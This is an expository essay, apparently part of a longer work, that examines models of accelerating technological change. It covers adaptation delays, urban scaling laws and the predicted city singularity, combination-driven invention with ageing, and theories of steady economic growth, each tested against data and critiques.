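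Real swings could not grow forever. *Delay equations in biology*, a set of teaching notes, models a population that crowding limits only after a delay, as can happen with the deer herd. When the growth rate is 2 and the delay is 1, their product is above π/2 and the population oscillates. A society that takes too long to respond might similarly alternate between neglecting new technology and overreacting to it.

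If b isn't zero, the equation has both an immediate and a delayed term, and its stability conditions are harder to work out. *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) analyzes equations of this type. With a at 10 percent, raising b from zero to 9 percent shortens the longest tolerable delay from 15.7 years to about 10.3, while a brake (b at −5 percent) lengthens it to about 24.

Stronger adaptation makes delay more dangerous. In the earlier example, a society had to raise a from 10 to 40 percent to keep its gap at 0.2 when g rose from 2 to 8 percent. That increase in a cuts the longest delay it can tolerate from 15.7 years to 3.9. A government that keeps passing laws ten years late therefore can't compensate by making them more sweeping.

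### Adjustment time and the limits of assimilation

In the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues wrote that every change in the normal way of doing things requires "an adjustment time" while people restructure their social system around it. Technology can change rapidly, they wrote, but political and social institutions generally change very slowly. Pueyo quotes this passage to support his argument but leaves out the next sentence, which would also have supported it. It says that institutions "almost never change in anticipation of a social need", only in response to one. If that is right, adaptation can't start until a gap has opened.

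They compared the problem to driving. A driver is used to the short delay between seeing the road and reacting, and knows not to go too fast. A blindfolded driver who relies on a passenger's directions has a longer delay and can stay safe only by slowing down. The comparison shows that speed matters, which the stability condition a × τ < π/2 misses because it doesn't include g. The gap still settles at a faster pace, but it grows wider before anyone reacts. With a delay of ten years and no gap at the start, the gap reaches 0.2 before adaptation begins if g is 2 percent, and 0.8 if g is 8 percent. That difference matters a great deal if a society can't survive a gap beyond a certain width.

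Meadows and colleagues also believed that humanity had discovered virtually nothing new that would speed up social change, while exponential growth was creating pressures faster and faster. In the model's terms, they thought *a* was roughly fixed. They gave no measurement of *a*, and the claim did not come from their computer simulations, which, as they acknowledged, left out the social side effects of new technologies. Their judgment is plausible because they had thought hard about delays, but Crawford's examples are evidence against it.

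Pueyo makes the limit more explicit by drawing on bounded rationality, the idea that people have a limited capacity to process information and make decisions. He argues that this limits both their ability to cope with change and their ability to become more adaptable, so pressure that grows exponentially must eventually exceed what they can cope with. He compares this to the damage ecosystems suffer when species can't keep up with a changing environment. He adds that competition between firms makes it harder for institutions to develop remedies.

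This is an argument for a ceiling on the number of innovations per year. By "accelerating innovation", Pueyo means that this number rises, which can happen even if g is constant. Imagine a society with 1,000 technologies whose number grows by 2 percent a year. It gets 20 new ones in the first year and about 145 a year after a century. If it can absorb at most 50 a year, it keeps up for the first 46 years, and then a backlog starts to grow. If it can absorb up to 5 percent of the existing number each year, which is also 50 at the start, it never falls behind.

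Pueyo's conclusion depends on whether the limit is a fixed number of innovations or a percentage. A person's attention and a legislature's working hours seem fixed, but nobody has to adapt to every innovation. Surgeons learn new operations, farmers learn about new seeds, and a society can train more specialists or set up more agencies as technology grows. Specialization probably makes the limit looser than one person's limits would suggest, though it helps less with technologies that affect everybody at once.

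Pueyo gives reasons for a ceiling and for a growing number of innovations, but no figures for the ceiling, the speed of adaptation or the delay. He expects the number to grow if innovations increase in line with cumulative production or some power of it, and he cites evidence from patents for this relationship. If innovations increased only with the logarithm of cumulative production, exponential growth in production would not make them accelerate.

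Pueyo's argument becomes stronger if g rises, which he expects to happen through "second-order innovation", in which people automate design and so change how innovation works. Innovation could then grow faster than exponentially, and even a ceiling set as a percentage would eventually be too low. Pueyo thinks competing firms would respond by automating decisions that people could no longer make quickly enough. This would count as a higher ceiling in the model, but Pueyo considers it a danger because the decisions could become unintelligible and steer economies away from human interests. The disagreement is about what L should measure, since machines can adapt without society adapting in the sense that people care about.

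He concludes that the pace of innovation should match people's capacity to adapt and institutions' capacity to prepare, and that societies should therefore abandon indefinite growth. This means deliberately lowering g. If the ceiling is a fixed number of innovations, a strong brake on innovation seems to be the only option. If adaptation can grow along with technology, training people and shortening delays might be enough.

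### Unequal gaps and permanent harms

A single L for a whole society averages over people with very different gaps. Meadows and colleagues reported that agricultural production in Mexico, where the Green Revolution began, grew by an average of 5 percent a year from 1940 to 1960. But between 1950 and 1960, the average landless laborer's work fell from 194 days a year to 100, and his real income fell from $68 to $56. Three percent of the farms produced 80 percent of the increase in production. An average weighted by output would show Mexican farming adapting very well. In the Indian Punjab, where land ownership was much more equal, farm jobs grew faster than the population.

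The model also assumes that people can close any gap later. They can eventually retrain a worker or repeal a bad law, but they can't bring back an extinct species or undo a nuclear war. A gap that stays at 0.2 for centuries may therefore be worse than one that reaches 0.8 and then closes, if the smaller gap leaves a dangerous weapon without adequate control the whole time. L doesn't distinguish a society that is behind in regulating kitchen appliances from one that is equally far behind in controlling pathogens. The equation also counts innovations that narrow the gap, such as a vaccine, only as more technology to adapt to.

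When a harm is permanent, adaptation has to come before the technology spreads. The Club of Rome report proposed that societies find out beforehand what side effects a new technology would have if used on a large scale, what social changes it would require and how long those would take. The proposal is sensible, but the same report had observed that institutions almost never do this kind of work in advance.

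## A treadmill derived from the growth of cities

The treadmill argument depends on each major innovation being due sooner than the last. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) derives a reason for this from statistics about cities. Geoffrey West was one of the paper's five authors, and Wong and Bartlett later extended this treadmill to whole civilizations. The paper takes a measured relationship between a city's population and what its people produce, and puts it into an equation for growth.

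### What larger cities have more of

The data covered patents, wages, crime, roads and much else, mostly for American cities, with some figures from China and Europe. As far as possible, a city meant a unified labor market, an urban core together with the surrounding districts from which many people commute. Bettencourt and colleagues fitted each quantity Y to the formula

Y = Y0 × N^β

where N is the city's population and Y0 is a constant that sets the overall level. The exponent β describes how Y changes with size. If β is 1, a city with twice as many people has twice as much of Y. If β is above 1 it has more than twice as much, and if β is below 1 it has less. The last column of the table follows from the exponents by arithmetic.

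| Quantity | Country and year | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing | US, 1990 | 1.00 | none |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | −11% |
| Gasoline stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 | −15% |

Infrastructure has exponents of around 0.8, because people in a large city can share roads and cables. Things that each person needs, such as a home or a job, have exponents close to 1. Wealth and innovation have exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3, which the paper attributes to social interaction, because people in a larger city meet more people and pick up more ideas. They also catch more diseases, and new AIDS cases had an exponent of 1.23.

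An animal's energy use, by contrast, rises only with about the 3/4 power of its mass, so an elephant uses less energy per gram than a mouse, and its heart beats more slowly. Bettencourt and colleagues predicted that life in cities would instead speed up with size, and found that people do walk faster in larger cities. This evidence is thin. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011) that it comes from researchers who visited 15 cities, towns and villages and timed people walking fifty feet.

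### From scaling to a singularity

In the growth equation, a city's people first use their resources to maintain themselves, at a cost of R per person per year. Whatever is left pays for growth, and each additional person costs E. The number of people added per year is therefore

dN/dt = (Y0/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

Dividing by N gives the percentage growth rate, which is output per person minus R, all divided by E. The city's growth path therefore depends on whether output per person falls, stays the same or rises as the city grows.

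Suppose each person in a city of one million produces 1.2 units a year, R is 1 and E is 20. The city grows by (1.2 − 1) ÷ 20, or 1 percent, in the first year. The table shows its later population, in millions, for three values of β. The numbers are invented.

| β | Start | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 150 | Year 200 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | levels off at 3.4 |
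| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 | keeps growing by 1 percent a year |
| 1.15 | 1 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 36 | 2,800 | infinite in year 239 |

With β at 0.85, output per person falls as the city grows. At 3.4 million people it only just covers maintenance, so growth stops, much as it does in an animal. With β at 1, output per person stays constant and growth is exponential. With β at 1.15, output per person rises as the city grows, so growth accelerates. At 10 million inhabitants, the city is growing by 3.5 percent a year.

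The same positive feedback can also shrink a city. In this example, a city with fewer than about 300,000 people can't cover its maintenance, so it loses people, which lowers its output per person further. If a shortage raised R from 1 to 1.3, even the city of one million would start to shrink. Bettencourt and colleagues therefore expect unchecked growth to end in stagnation and collapse, because resources run short before the population can become infinite.

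The singularity depends on R, the cost of maintaining a person, staying constant while output per person rises, and this is doubtful. The same paper reports that housing and similar costs also rise faster than population, roughly in step with wealth. In the example, if R rose from 1 to 1.5 by the time the city reached 10 million people, the city would still be growing by only about 1 percent a year. More complicated costs are considered in a supplement, but the treadmill in the main text is derived from the simple version.

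### Why each innovation is due sooner

A later paper by two of the researchers and a new colleague, Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, gives an approximate formula for the years left until the singularity. With E included, it is

tc ≈ E ÷ ((β − 1) × Y0 × N^(β − 1))

To escape collapse, a city needs a major innovation within the time tc. In the model, such an innovation changes the constants and starts a new growth curve from the city's population at that point. Because that population is larger than the one the previous curve started from, the new tc is shorter, and the city needs its next major innovation sooner. For a city of one million, the 2007 paper puts tc at roughly 50 years, assuming that a person takes about 20 years to reach productive maturity.

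If β is 1.15 and the population rises tenfold in each cycle, each cycle lasts 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, times as long as the one before. A first cycle of 50 years would be followed by cycles of 35, 25 and 18 years. Infinitely many cycles would add up to

1 + 0.71 + 0.71² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 3.4

times the first, or about 171 years. Resets therefore postpone the singularity without removing it, and the treadmill cannot run forever on its own assumptions. If the population only doubled in each cycle, the total would be about ten times the first cycle, which is still finite. A real city would run out of people much earlier. With tenfold growth, the city of one million would begin its fifth cycle with ten billion inhabitants.

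This calculation assumes the constants are the same in every cycle. If E/Y0 rose by 41 percent each time, every cycle would last equally long. That could happen if, for example, people needed ever longer educations before they became productive. But a useful innovation would normally raise Y0, which shortens tc. The paper says that a reset brings new constants but doesn't say how they differ from the old ones, so the shortening of the cycles depends as much on an assumption about resets as on the calculation.

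It is also unclear why a reset would postpone the singularity. The total of 171 years is based on each cycle lasting almost until its own singularity. A population that followed the equation exactly would grow tenfold in only 29 percent of that time, and all the cycles would then add up to 50 years, which is when the singularity was originally due. Any postponement has to come from less favorable constants or from pauses in which growth falls below the curve. If each pause lasted at least five years, infinitely many cycles would take infinitely long, and there would be no singularity.

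### New York, and the world

The 2007 paper's own evidence for successive cycles is the population of New York City. The city's growth rate accelerated in periods separated by brief slowdowns, and the later periods of acceleration were shorter. The formula for tc fits these periods well if β is 1.09. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from only one city, and the main text doesn't match the periods to particular innovations. Bettencourt and colleagues also cite world population data and Ray Kurzweil's waves of technological change as consistent with their cycles.

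The growth equation can be tested more directly, because with β above 1 it implies that large cities grow by a higher percentage than small ones. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026), in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, measured this with satellite data on cities in 99 countries from 1975 to 2025 and with American census data from 1850 to 2020. Dirk Helbing worked on both this paper and the 2007 one. In the less urbanized countries, cities of more than a million people grew 7.3 percent faster than the national average, while in the more urbanized countries they grew at the average rate. The same change happened over time in the United States and South Korea, where large cities had a strong early advantage that later mostly disappeared.

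This is fairly strong evidence that the feedback from city size to population growth weakens as a country urbanizes. The study separates some suburbs from their cities, which makes large cities appear to grow more slowly than they do, but the pattern changed little when Musso and colleagues used a definition based on commuting. However, they measured only population, and a city might stop attracting people while its residents went on inventing things faster.

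West has since applied the argument to the whole world. In the Santa Fe Institute podcast interview *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles*, he says that people in the past could expect life to be much the same after fifty or sixty years, but that a lifetime now includes at least one major innovation and probably two. When world population passed seven billion, the Santa Fe Institute quoted him as saying that we would eventually need something like an industrial revolution "every year".

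That doesn't follow from the data on cities. The exponents come from comparing cities that trade with one another, and we have no larger or smaller worlds to compare with ours. An earlier attempt to generalize the theory also went badly. The 2007 paper described the treadmill as very likely to apply to companies as well. But according to a summary of his talk *The Universal Laws of Growth and Pace*, West (2017) said that companies innovate less as they grow, their sales and profits fail to keep up with their size, and they eventually taper off and die. On his account, then, one kind of social organization can be superlinear and another sublinear, so we would need separate evidence to show which kind the world economy resembles.

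The same summary says that cities solve problems even faster than they create them. If that were true, the adaptation gap might stay bounded while innovation accelerated. But neither the scaling rule nor the growth equation contains a measure of problems solved or adaptation.

### Does output follow a power law?

The singularity requires output per person to keep rising as cities get larger. Shalizi tested this with the economic output of 366 American metropolitan areas in 2006. He obtained an exponent of 1.12, in agreement with the 2007 paper, and population explained 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of total output. That figure is high mostly because a city with more people produces more. Population would have explained 94 percent even if output per person had nothing to do with city size.

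The power law explained only 24 percent of the variation in output per person. Its prediction for a randomly chosen city would typically be off by about 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for guessing the same figure for every city. A logarithmic curve did about as well, and so did a logistic curve, on which output per person levels off in the largest cities.

On the logistic curve, a very large city has a constant output per person, so the growth equation gives exponential growth and no singularity. On the logarithmic curve, each tenfold rise in population takes less time than the one before but, as Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledged in 2013, the population never becomes infinite in a finite time. With the logarithmic curve that fits American personal income, and ignoring maintenance, a city of one million that took 50 years over its first tenfold rise would take 21 years over its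 tenth. The times for successive rises add up without limit, so this treadmill could keep speeding up forever, at least arithmetically.

In the same paper they defended the power law by looking at small towns. The logarithmic curve implies that output is zero below some population. Fitted to patents in American cities, it predicts no patents below about 200 people. Fitted to murders in Brazilian metropolitan areas, it predicts no murders below about 14,000 people, although smaller municipalities do have murders. This is a good reason to prefer a power law for small places, but it doesn't help much with the treadmill, which depends on what happens in very large cities. They also conceded that the two kinds of growth are very hard to tell apart except close to the singularity.

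Shalizi thinks the modest advantage of large cities is better explained by their industries than by their size. A surgeon needs more patients than a village can supply, and a professor of surgery needs more students than a town can supply, so specialists gather in large cities and serve the surrounding places. When he controlled for four specialist industries, such as finance and professional services, in the 133 cities with complete data, size made no measurable difference to output per person.

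A city's size could still be what attracts the specialists. Shalizi finds it implausible that adding people to a city would automatically change its industries, but this seems quite possible over several decades. If he is right, though, a city's advantage depends partly on serving smaller places, and the world as a whole has no smaller places to serve.

### Which city, and over what time?

The exponents also depend on how a city's boundary is drawn. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) compares cities defined by their built-up area with cities defined by commuting, and finds that the same quantity can fall into different scaling regimes. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) calls this a serious problem because whether the exponent is above or below 1 matters more than its exact value. Both matter for the treadmill, since each tenfold cycle lasts 0.89 times as long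 as the last if β is 1.05, but the cycles don't get shorter if β is 1. According to *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), the choice of statistical method can also affect the estimate.

Bettencourt and colleagues replied in 2013 that cities should be defined as connected social networks, and that bad boundaries tend to hide the effects of size. They showed mathematically that treating two cities as one pulls the exponent toward 1, and that cutting a city into pieces can do the same. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum* later found that extending a city's boundary into its thinly populated fringe often moved exponents below 1 for infrastructure and emissions closer to 1. So a disagreement between definitions doesn't show that the effect is absent, but the estimate depends on how well the boundary is drawn. The boundaries of American metropolitan areas, for example, follow county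 lines.

A more basic objection is that the exponents compare different cities at one date, while the growth equation follows one city over time. Using those exponents in the equation treats a small city as an early stage of a large one, although the two may have different histories, industries and geography. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, looked at wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. The exponent was 1.13 across cities in 2006, but averaged about 4 to 5 when they followed each city through time. In a group of 19 cities, built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population within each city, but the exponent across cities was 0.5 to 0.7. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) similarly reports that built-up area grows more slowly than population across cities but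 faster than population over time in most of them.

In *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*, Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020) answer that exponents measured over time mix the effect of size with everything else that changes. If a city's population grows by 1 percent a year and its total wages by 4 percent, its exponent over time is about 4, even if wages rose because new technology reached every city in the country. If its population stops growing, the exponent becomes infinite. In *Urban scaling theory*, Lobo, Bettencourt and Ortman (2025) still attribute some of the criticism to misunderstandings about the research's nature and purpose.

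The 2020 reply is convincing about the figure of 4 to 5, which clearly isn't the effect of city size alone. But if most wage growth came from something other than city size, then Y0 was rising, which is a problem for the treadmill because the growth equation holds Y0 constant within each cycle. The authors had already accepted in 2013 that changes in Y0 "cannot be ignored" and that real cities grow in more complicated ways than the equation describes.

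The best evidence for applying the exponents to change over time comes from Brazil. In *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities*, Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2019) followed economic output and the length of water networks in 5,507 municipalities. Each municipality had its own exponent, but the average came close to the exponent across cities once they removed external influences and left out places that were hardly growing. This suggests that a comparison at one date contains some information about growth, although the individual exponents vary too much for their average to predict when a particular city's next innovation is due.

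Scaling across cities also seems to persist over time. *Analyzing urban scaling laws in the United States over 115 years* (Burghardt, Uhl and colleagues, 2024) compares infrastructure with population in 857 metropolitan areas from 1900 to 2015. The exponents stayed close to the theoretical ones throughout but varied by region. Urban scaling is therefore unlikely to be an accident of recent data, but the singularity depends on the scaling of wealth and innovation, not of infrastructure.

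## Models of how inventions combine and replace one another

The treadmill derived from cities depends on population. In other models, invention accelerates because people often make new things by combining old ones. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Each invention can become part of later ones, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of inventions. Ten inventions can be paired in 45 ways, and twenty in 190.

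Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution. They assume that people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and show that this process was certain to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. The model can't explain why the takeoff began in Britain, but it is another reason not to mistake a long period of slow change for a steady state. What happens after the takeoff depends on what else a model includes.

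### Old inventions that fade

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, find that whether this process leads to a finite-time singularity depends on how many earlier inventions go into a new one (k) and how quickly old inventions fall out of use.

If k is 2 and inventions never age, the number of inventions N grows according to

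dN/dt = μN²

where μ sets how often a pair yields something new. Doubling N quadruples the number of new inventions per year. The percentage growth rate therefore doubles, so growth is hyperbolic.

The first kind of ageing they consider is slow. The chance that inventors reuse an invention falls in proportion to its age raised to the power −γ. If γ is 0.5, inventors are a tenth as likely to reuse an invention of age 100 as one of age 1, and a hundredth as likely if its age is 10,000, so even very old inventions keep some influence. Adding up these chances gives a usable stock that grows as N^(1−γ). Each new invention draws on that stock k times, so

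dN/dt ∝ N^((1−γ)k)

There is a singularity if the exponent is above 1. For γ below 1, this requires k, the number of inventions combined at a time, to be greater than 1/(1−γ). When γ is 0.3, the threshold is about 1.43, so combining pairs is enough. When γ is 0.5, the threshold is 2, and pairs produce exponential growth. When γ is 0.6, the threshold is 2.5, so pairs no longer produce a singularity.

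The second kind of ageing is exponential, so each equal-sized batch of later inventions cuts the chance of reuse by the same proportion. The table compares the two kinds when k is 2. In every row, the number of inventions starts at 1,000 and initially grows by 2 percent a year. These numbers are made up, and so is the speed of ageing in the last row, where 5,000 later inventions cut the chance of reuse by 63 percent.

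| Ageing | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no value | no value | no value | infinite in year 50 |
| Slow, γ = 0.3 | 3,600 | 56,000 | no value | infinite in year 125 |
| Slow, γ = 0.5 | 2,700 | 7,400 | 55,000 | keeps growing by 2 percent a year |
| Slow, γ = 0.6 | 2,500 | 5,400 | 19,000 | keeps growing, by a falling percentage |
| Exponential | 5,200 | 31,000 | 92,000 | about 610 new inventions a year |

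Even without a singularity, the number of new inventions per year can keep rising. With γ at 0.6, the growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1.1 percent by year 200, but new inventions rise from 20 to about 210 per year. A society that could absorb only a fixed number each year would still fall behind.

Only exponential ageing produces a steady pace. Solé and colleagues describe an expanding "black hole" of inventions that are too old for anyone to combine. Eventually, inventions become too old to combine as fast as people make new ones. The usable stock and the yearly number of new inventions then stay constant, whatever the value of k.

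The last row also shows how early growth can mislead forecasts. In year 50 it is ahead of every row with slow ageing, including the one heading for infinity, because growth under exponential ageing is nearly hyperbolic at first. Anyone comparing the curves at that date would probably have misjudged which one was heading for infinity.

### Age in inventions or in years

In these formulas, an invention's "age" is the number of inventions that came after it, not a number of years, so inventions age faster when the pace of invention rises. In Solé and colleagues' numerical example, an invention loses half its usefulness after about 350,000 later inventions. At the example's final pace of 200,000 inventions a year, that takes less than two years, which seems very quick for a pump or an engine.

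How inventions age strongly affects the outcome. Suppose, in a variant not in the paper, that they age by the calendar instead, so that a fixed share of the stock goes out of use each year. A stock of 1,000 usable inventions yields 20 new ones a year, and the yield rises with the square of the stock. If 1 percent goes out of use each year, the stock at first gains 20 inventions a year and loses 10. By the time it reaches 2,000, it gains 80 a year and loses 20, and it becomes infinite in year 69. If 4 percent goes out of use each year, the stock at first gains 20 a year and loses 40. By the time it has shrunk to 500, it gains 5 a year and loses 20, and invention gradually dies out.

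So when age is measured in calendar time, exponential ageing no longer guarantees a steady pace. The model gives either a singularity or a standstill, except at an unstable balance between them. It is partly realistic to measure age in calendar time and partly realistic to measure it by the number of later inventions. Better inventions displace older ones, as light bulbs displaced candles, and that kind of ageing depends on how many inventions follow. But people also retire and forget skills at much the same speed whether or not anyone is inventing.

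### A singularity in 2027

The 2014 paper compares the model without ageing to American patents from 1835 to 2010. Solé and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the last part of the series, trying different dates for the singularity, and 2027 gave the best fit. The fitted exponent was close to the one that pairwise combination implies.

Patent growth looked hyperbolic only in the last few decades. During the Industrial Revolution, the number of new patents per year rose roughly in proportion to the total, so growth was exponential. In the next period, which included the Depression and both world wars, the number rose in proportion to about the square root of the total. The forecast therefore assumes that the most recent pattern would continue, even though the pattern had already changed twice.

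Solé and colleagues were cautious about the date. They wrote that deciding which part of the series to fit was "far from simple", because economic conditions and the patent office's policies had caused some of the rapid changes. The paper also gives two different starting points for the fit, after 1980 in the text and after 1950 in the graph's caption. The peer-reviewed version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (2016), omits the fit and states that the model isn't meant to reproduce the patent record.

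That version adds a second way of inventing, which is to modify a single invention or apply it in a new field. By itself, this gives exponential growth. In the combined model, it accounts for most inventions at first, and combining pairs becomes important only after enough inventions have accumulated. A record can therefore change from exponential to hyperbolic growth without any change in how people invent. If ageing is strong enough, growth can then slow to a steady pace.

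Patents have not followed the 2027 curve, which implies that the total should have more than quadrupled between 2011 and 2024. The United States issued patent number 8,000,000 in August 2011 and number 12,000,000 in June 2024, an increase of only 50%. Heylighen's date of around 2040 is about 13 years later than 2027, which gives some idea of how imprecise the dates from such curves are.

Patents 10,000,001 to 11,000,000 took about three years to appear, and so did the next million. This is much closer to a steady pace than to a singularity, but it is weak evidence that inventions age exponentially, because the number of patents granted each year also depends on how many applications examiners can process.

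### More ideas than anyone can test

An older theory centers on a limit of that kind. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman argued that possible new ideas will be plentiful, and that our ability to turn them into usable ones is what ultimately limits growth. In the models above, however, testing a combination takes no resources.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the theory with 100 ideas, assuming that 1 percent of all pairs are useful. The 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for several rounds, but the number of untried pairs reaches about 1.6 million in the sixth round and 153 million in the seventh. At $1 million per pair, testing the seventh round would cost $153 trillion, more than seven times American economic output in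 2020.

From then on, the number of possible ideas hardly matters, because nobody can afford to test them all. Progress depends on how much people spend on research. New technologies raise incomes, and people put some of the extra income into research. Technology then improves by a constant percentage each year, so each year's improvement is larger than the last. Jones finds it somewhat disappointing that combination, the starting point of the theory, has essentially no role in determining the final growth rate.

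Steady growth also requires the useful share of combinations to stay constant. According to the essay, Weitzman showed that growth can halt if ideas become harder to combine and are important enough for progress, and that a singularity can occur if they become easier to combine. His model therefore allows most of the outcomes in dispute. Choosing between them requires knowing how the difficulty of combining ideas changes, which we can't learn from the model.

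Jones gets steady growth in a different way. In his model, ideas vary in quality, and people use only the best one they have found. If quality follows a standard bell curve, inventors need about six tries on average to beat a quality of 1, and more than three million to beat a quality of 5. Better ideas quickly become much harder to find, but the number of combinations of ingredients also rises very quickly. The two effects cancel out only if the number of ingredients that researchers have worked through keeps growing exponentially, which it does in the model because the number of researchers grows.

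As the essay points out, this assumes that researchers can sort through the combinations for free and spend money only on the promising ones. If every combination cost something to examine, progress would slow. Researchers may be unable to sort through them all even for free, since 266 ideas can combine in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, suggest that artificial intelligence could help by predicting which combinations are worth trying. According to the essay, however, they doubt it can overcome the problem in the long run, and progress in their model slows but never stops.

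All these limits apply only to inventors. They help the people who have to live with the inventions only if invention settles at a pace society can keep up with.

### Technologies that compete for people and resources

In *Exploring the conditions for sustainability with open-ended innovation* (2025, revised April 2026), Princepe, Quiñinao and colleagues assume that innovations keep arriving and model which ones spread. The model tracks the technologies, the number of people working with each, the total population N and the state of the environment E. Technologies use labor and natural resources, degrade the environment and add to population growth. Without them, the environment would recover to its original level E0. Each innovation is a new technology with randomly drawn properties.

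A new technology spreads only if its dependence on natural resources, divided by its labor productivity, is no greater than

κ = (N − L) ÷ (E0 − E)

where L is the number of people already working with some technology. The threshold κ is therefore the number of people still available divided by the damage to the environment. If 60 people are available and the environment is 20 units below its original level, κ is 3. A technology with a ratio of 2 spreads, while one with a ratio of 4 does not. If the damage increases to 40 units, κ falls to 1.5, and the technology that had spread can lose its place.

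The outcome depends mainly on a number α, which compares the labor productivity of technologies with how much they add to population growth. A low α represents labor-intensive work and high fertility, while a high α represents productive work and low fertility. The boundaries in the table come from the paper's main simulations and would differ with other settings.

| α | Population | Environment | Technologies |
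|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Becomes infinite at a finite date | Runs out first | Drive the runaway |
| 10 to 15 | Grows with the number of innovations | Shrinks toward zero | New ones add to old ones |
| Above 15 | Levels off | Returns toward its original state | New ones replace old ones |

The runaway resembles a 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that world population would become infinite in November 2026. The population can become infinite with a fixed set of technologies, so the runaway isn't an innovation treadmill. In the middle regime, a thousandfold rise in the number of innovations eventually raises the number of technologies in use a thousandfold and leaves a thousandth of the environment. In the third regime, the same rise increases the number of technologies in use only a hundredfold, because κ falls to a tenth and new technologies spread less easily. The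 remaining environmental damage also falls to a tenth.

The middle regime exists only if natural resources become harder to extract as they run out. If extraction stays equally easy, the runaway regime borders directly on the one in which new technologies replace old ones.

### Why population separates the regimes

In this model, the cleanliness of technologies shifts the results only gradually and does not decide whether the environment survives. The boundaries between regimes depend on α because of a positive feedback: more people can work with more technology, and more technology supports more people. Crowding counteracts this feedback. In a large population, both effects grow with the square of its size, so whichever starts out stronger stays stronger. If α is low, the feedback is stronger and nothing stops the growth.

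Environmental damage can't stop it either, because the damage holds a technology back only until the environment is gone. After that, the damage can't get worse, while the supply of workers keeps growing. If α is high enough, the population levels off, so new technologies have to compete for a limited number of workers. The threshold κ keeps falling, and the technologies that depend most on natural resources drop out. By assumption, these are also the most damaging technologies.

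The surprising part of the result depends a lot on how the model treats the environment. People in the model don't need the environment to survive, and extra labor can replace natural resources in production. If people starved once the soil was gone, technology's environmental impact would presumably matter much more. Princepe and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out resources with no substitute and ecosystems that collapse at a tipping point.

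More important for the present question, Princepe and colleagues measure time in innovations and assume that population, technologies and environment all settle after each innovation before the next one arrives. Whether society adapts that quickly is in dispute. If the system took 30 years to settle and an innovation arrived every five years, society would still be adjusting to about six of them at any time, and the calculated equilibria might never occur. We can therefore use the model to work out what society might settle into if adaptation keeps up, but not whether it will keep up.

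### Has invention leveled off in these ways?

In the model by Solé and colleagues, invention settles at a steady pace because old inventions become useless quickly enough. The patent evidence on this is mixed. Jones cites research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that more than 80 percent of technologies ever developed are still used in new patents, and that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. These findings are evidence against rapid ageing of broad technologies. They are weaker evidence about individual inventions, because inventors can keep using a technology such as the wheel long after they have forgotten almost every patent for one.

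Another study of American patents, which Solé and colleagues cite, found that new technological capabilities were appearing more slowly while inventors kept combining existing ones. If so, the number of capabilities may be leveling off while the number of inventions keeps growing.

In Weitzman's model, the limit is the cost of developing ideas, and the percentage growth rate levels off. The essay reports that output per person has grown at a remarkably constant rate for a hundred years, as his model predicts. Jones's model predicts the same, so this doesn't show that the cost of development is the reason. Jones also expects the yearly number of valuable new ideas to keep rising, and cites a large increase in patents and academic publications as support. If he is right, people could have to adapt to more innovations each year even while the growth rate stays steady.

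In the model by Princepe and colleagues, invention never levels off, because they supply the innovations from outside the model. The population does level off in the third regime. They note that this has happened in several industrialized countries, but acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether the environment generally recovers as economies mature.

Leveling off may also be temporary. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) applies the logistic curve to scientific ideas, but lets the ceiling move. When new ideas have nearly reached the ceiling, a largely unpredictable breakthrough raises it and growth starts again. On this view, a slowdown in new ideas can be a sign that a field is near its present ceiling, but it can't be used to predict how long that ceiling will last.

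## What growth economics says about steady growth

Weitzman's and Jones's models of invention both end in steady growth, the pattern growth economists most want to explain. Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. The main theories explain this stability differently, so they also differ on what would end it.

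### Why saving is not enough

Robert Solow's 1956 model describes how an economy builds up capital, such as machines and buildings. In a simple example, yearly output is √(K × W), where K is capital and W is effective work, which starts at 1. People invest a fifth of output in new capital, and 5 percent of existing capital wears out each year.

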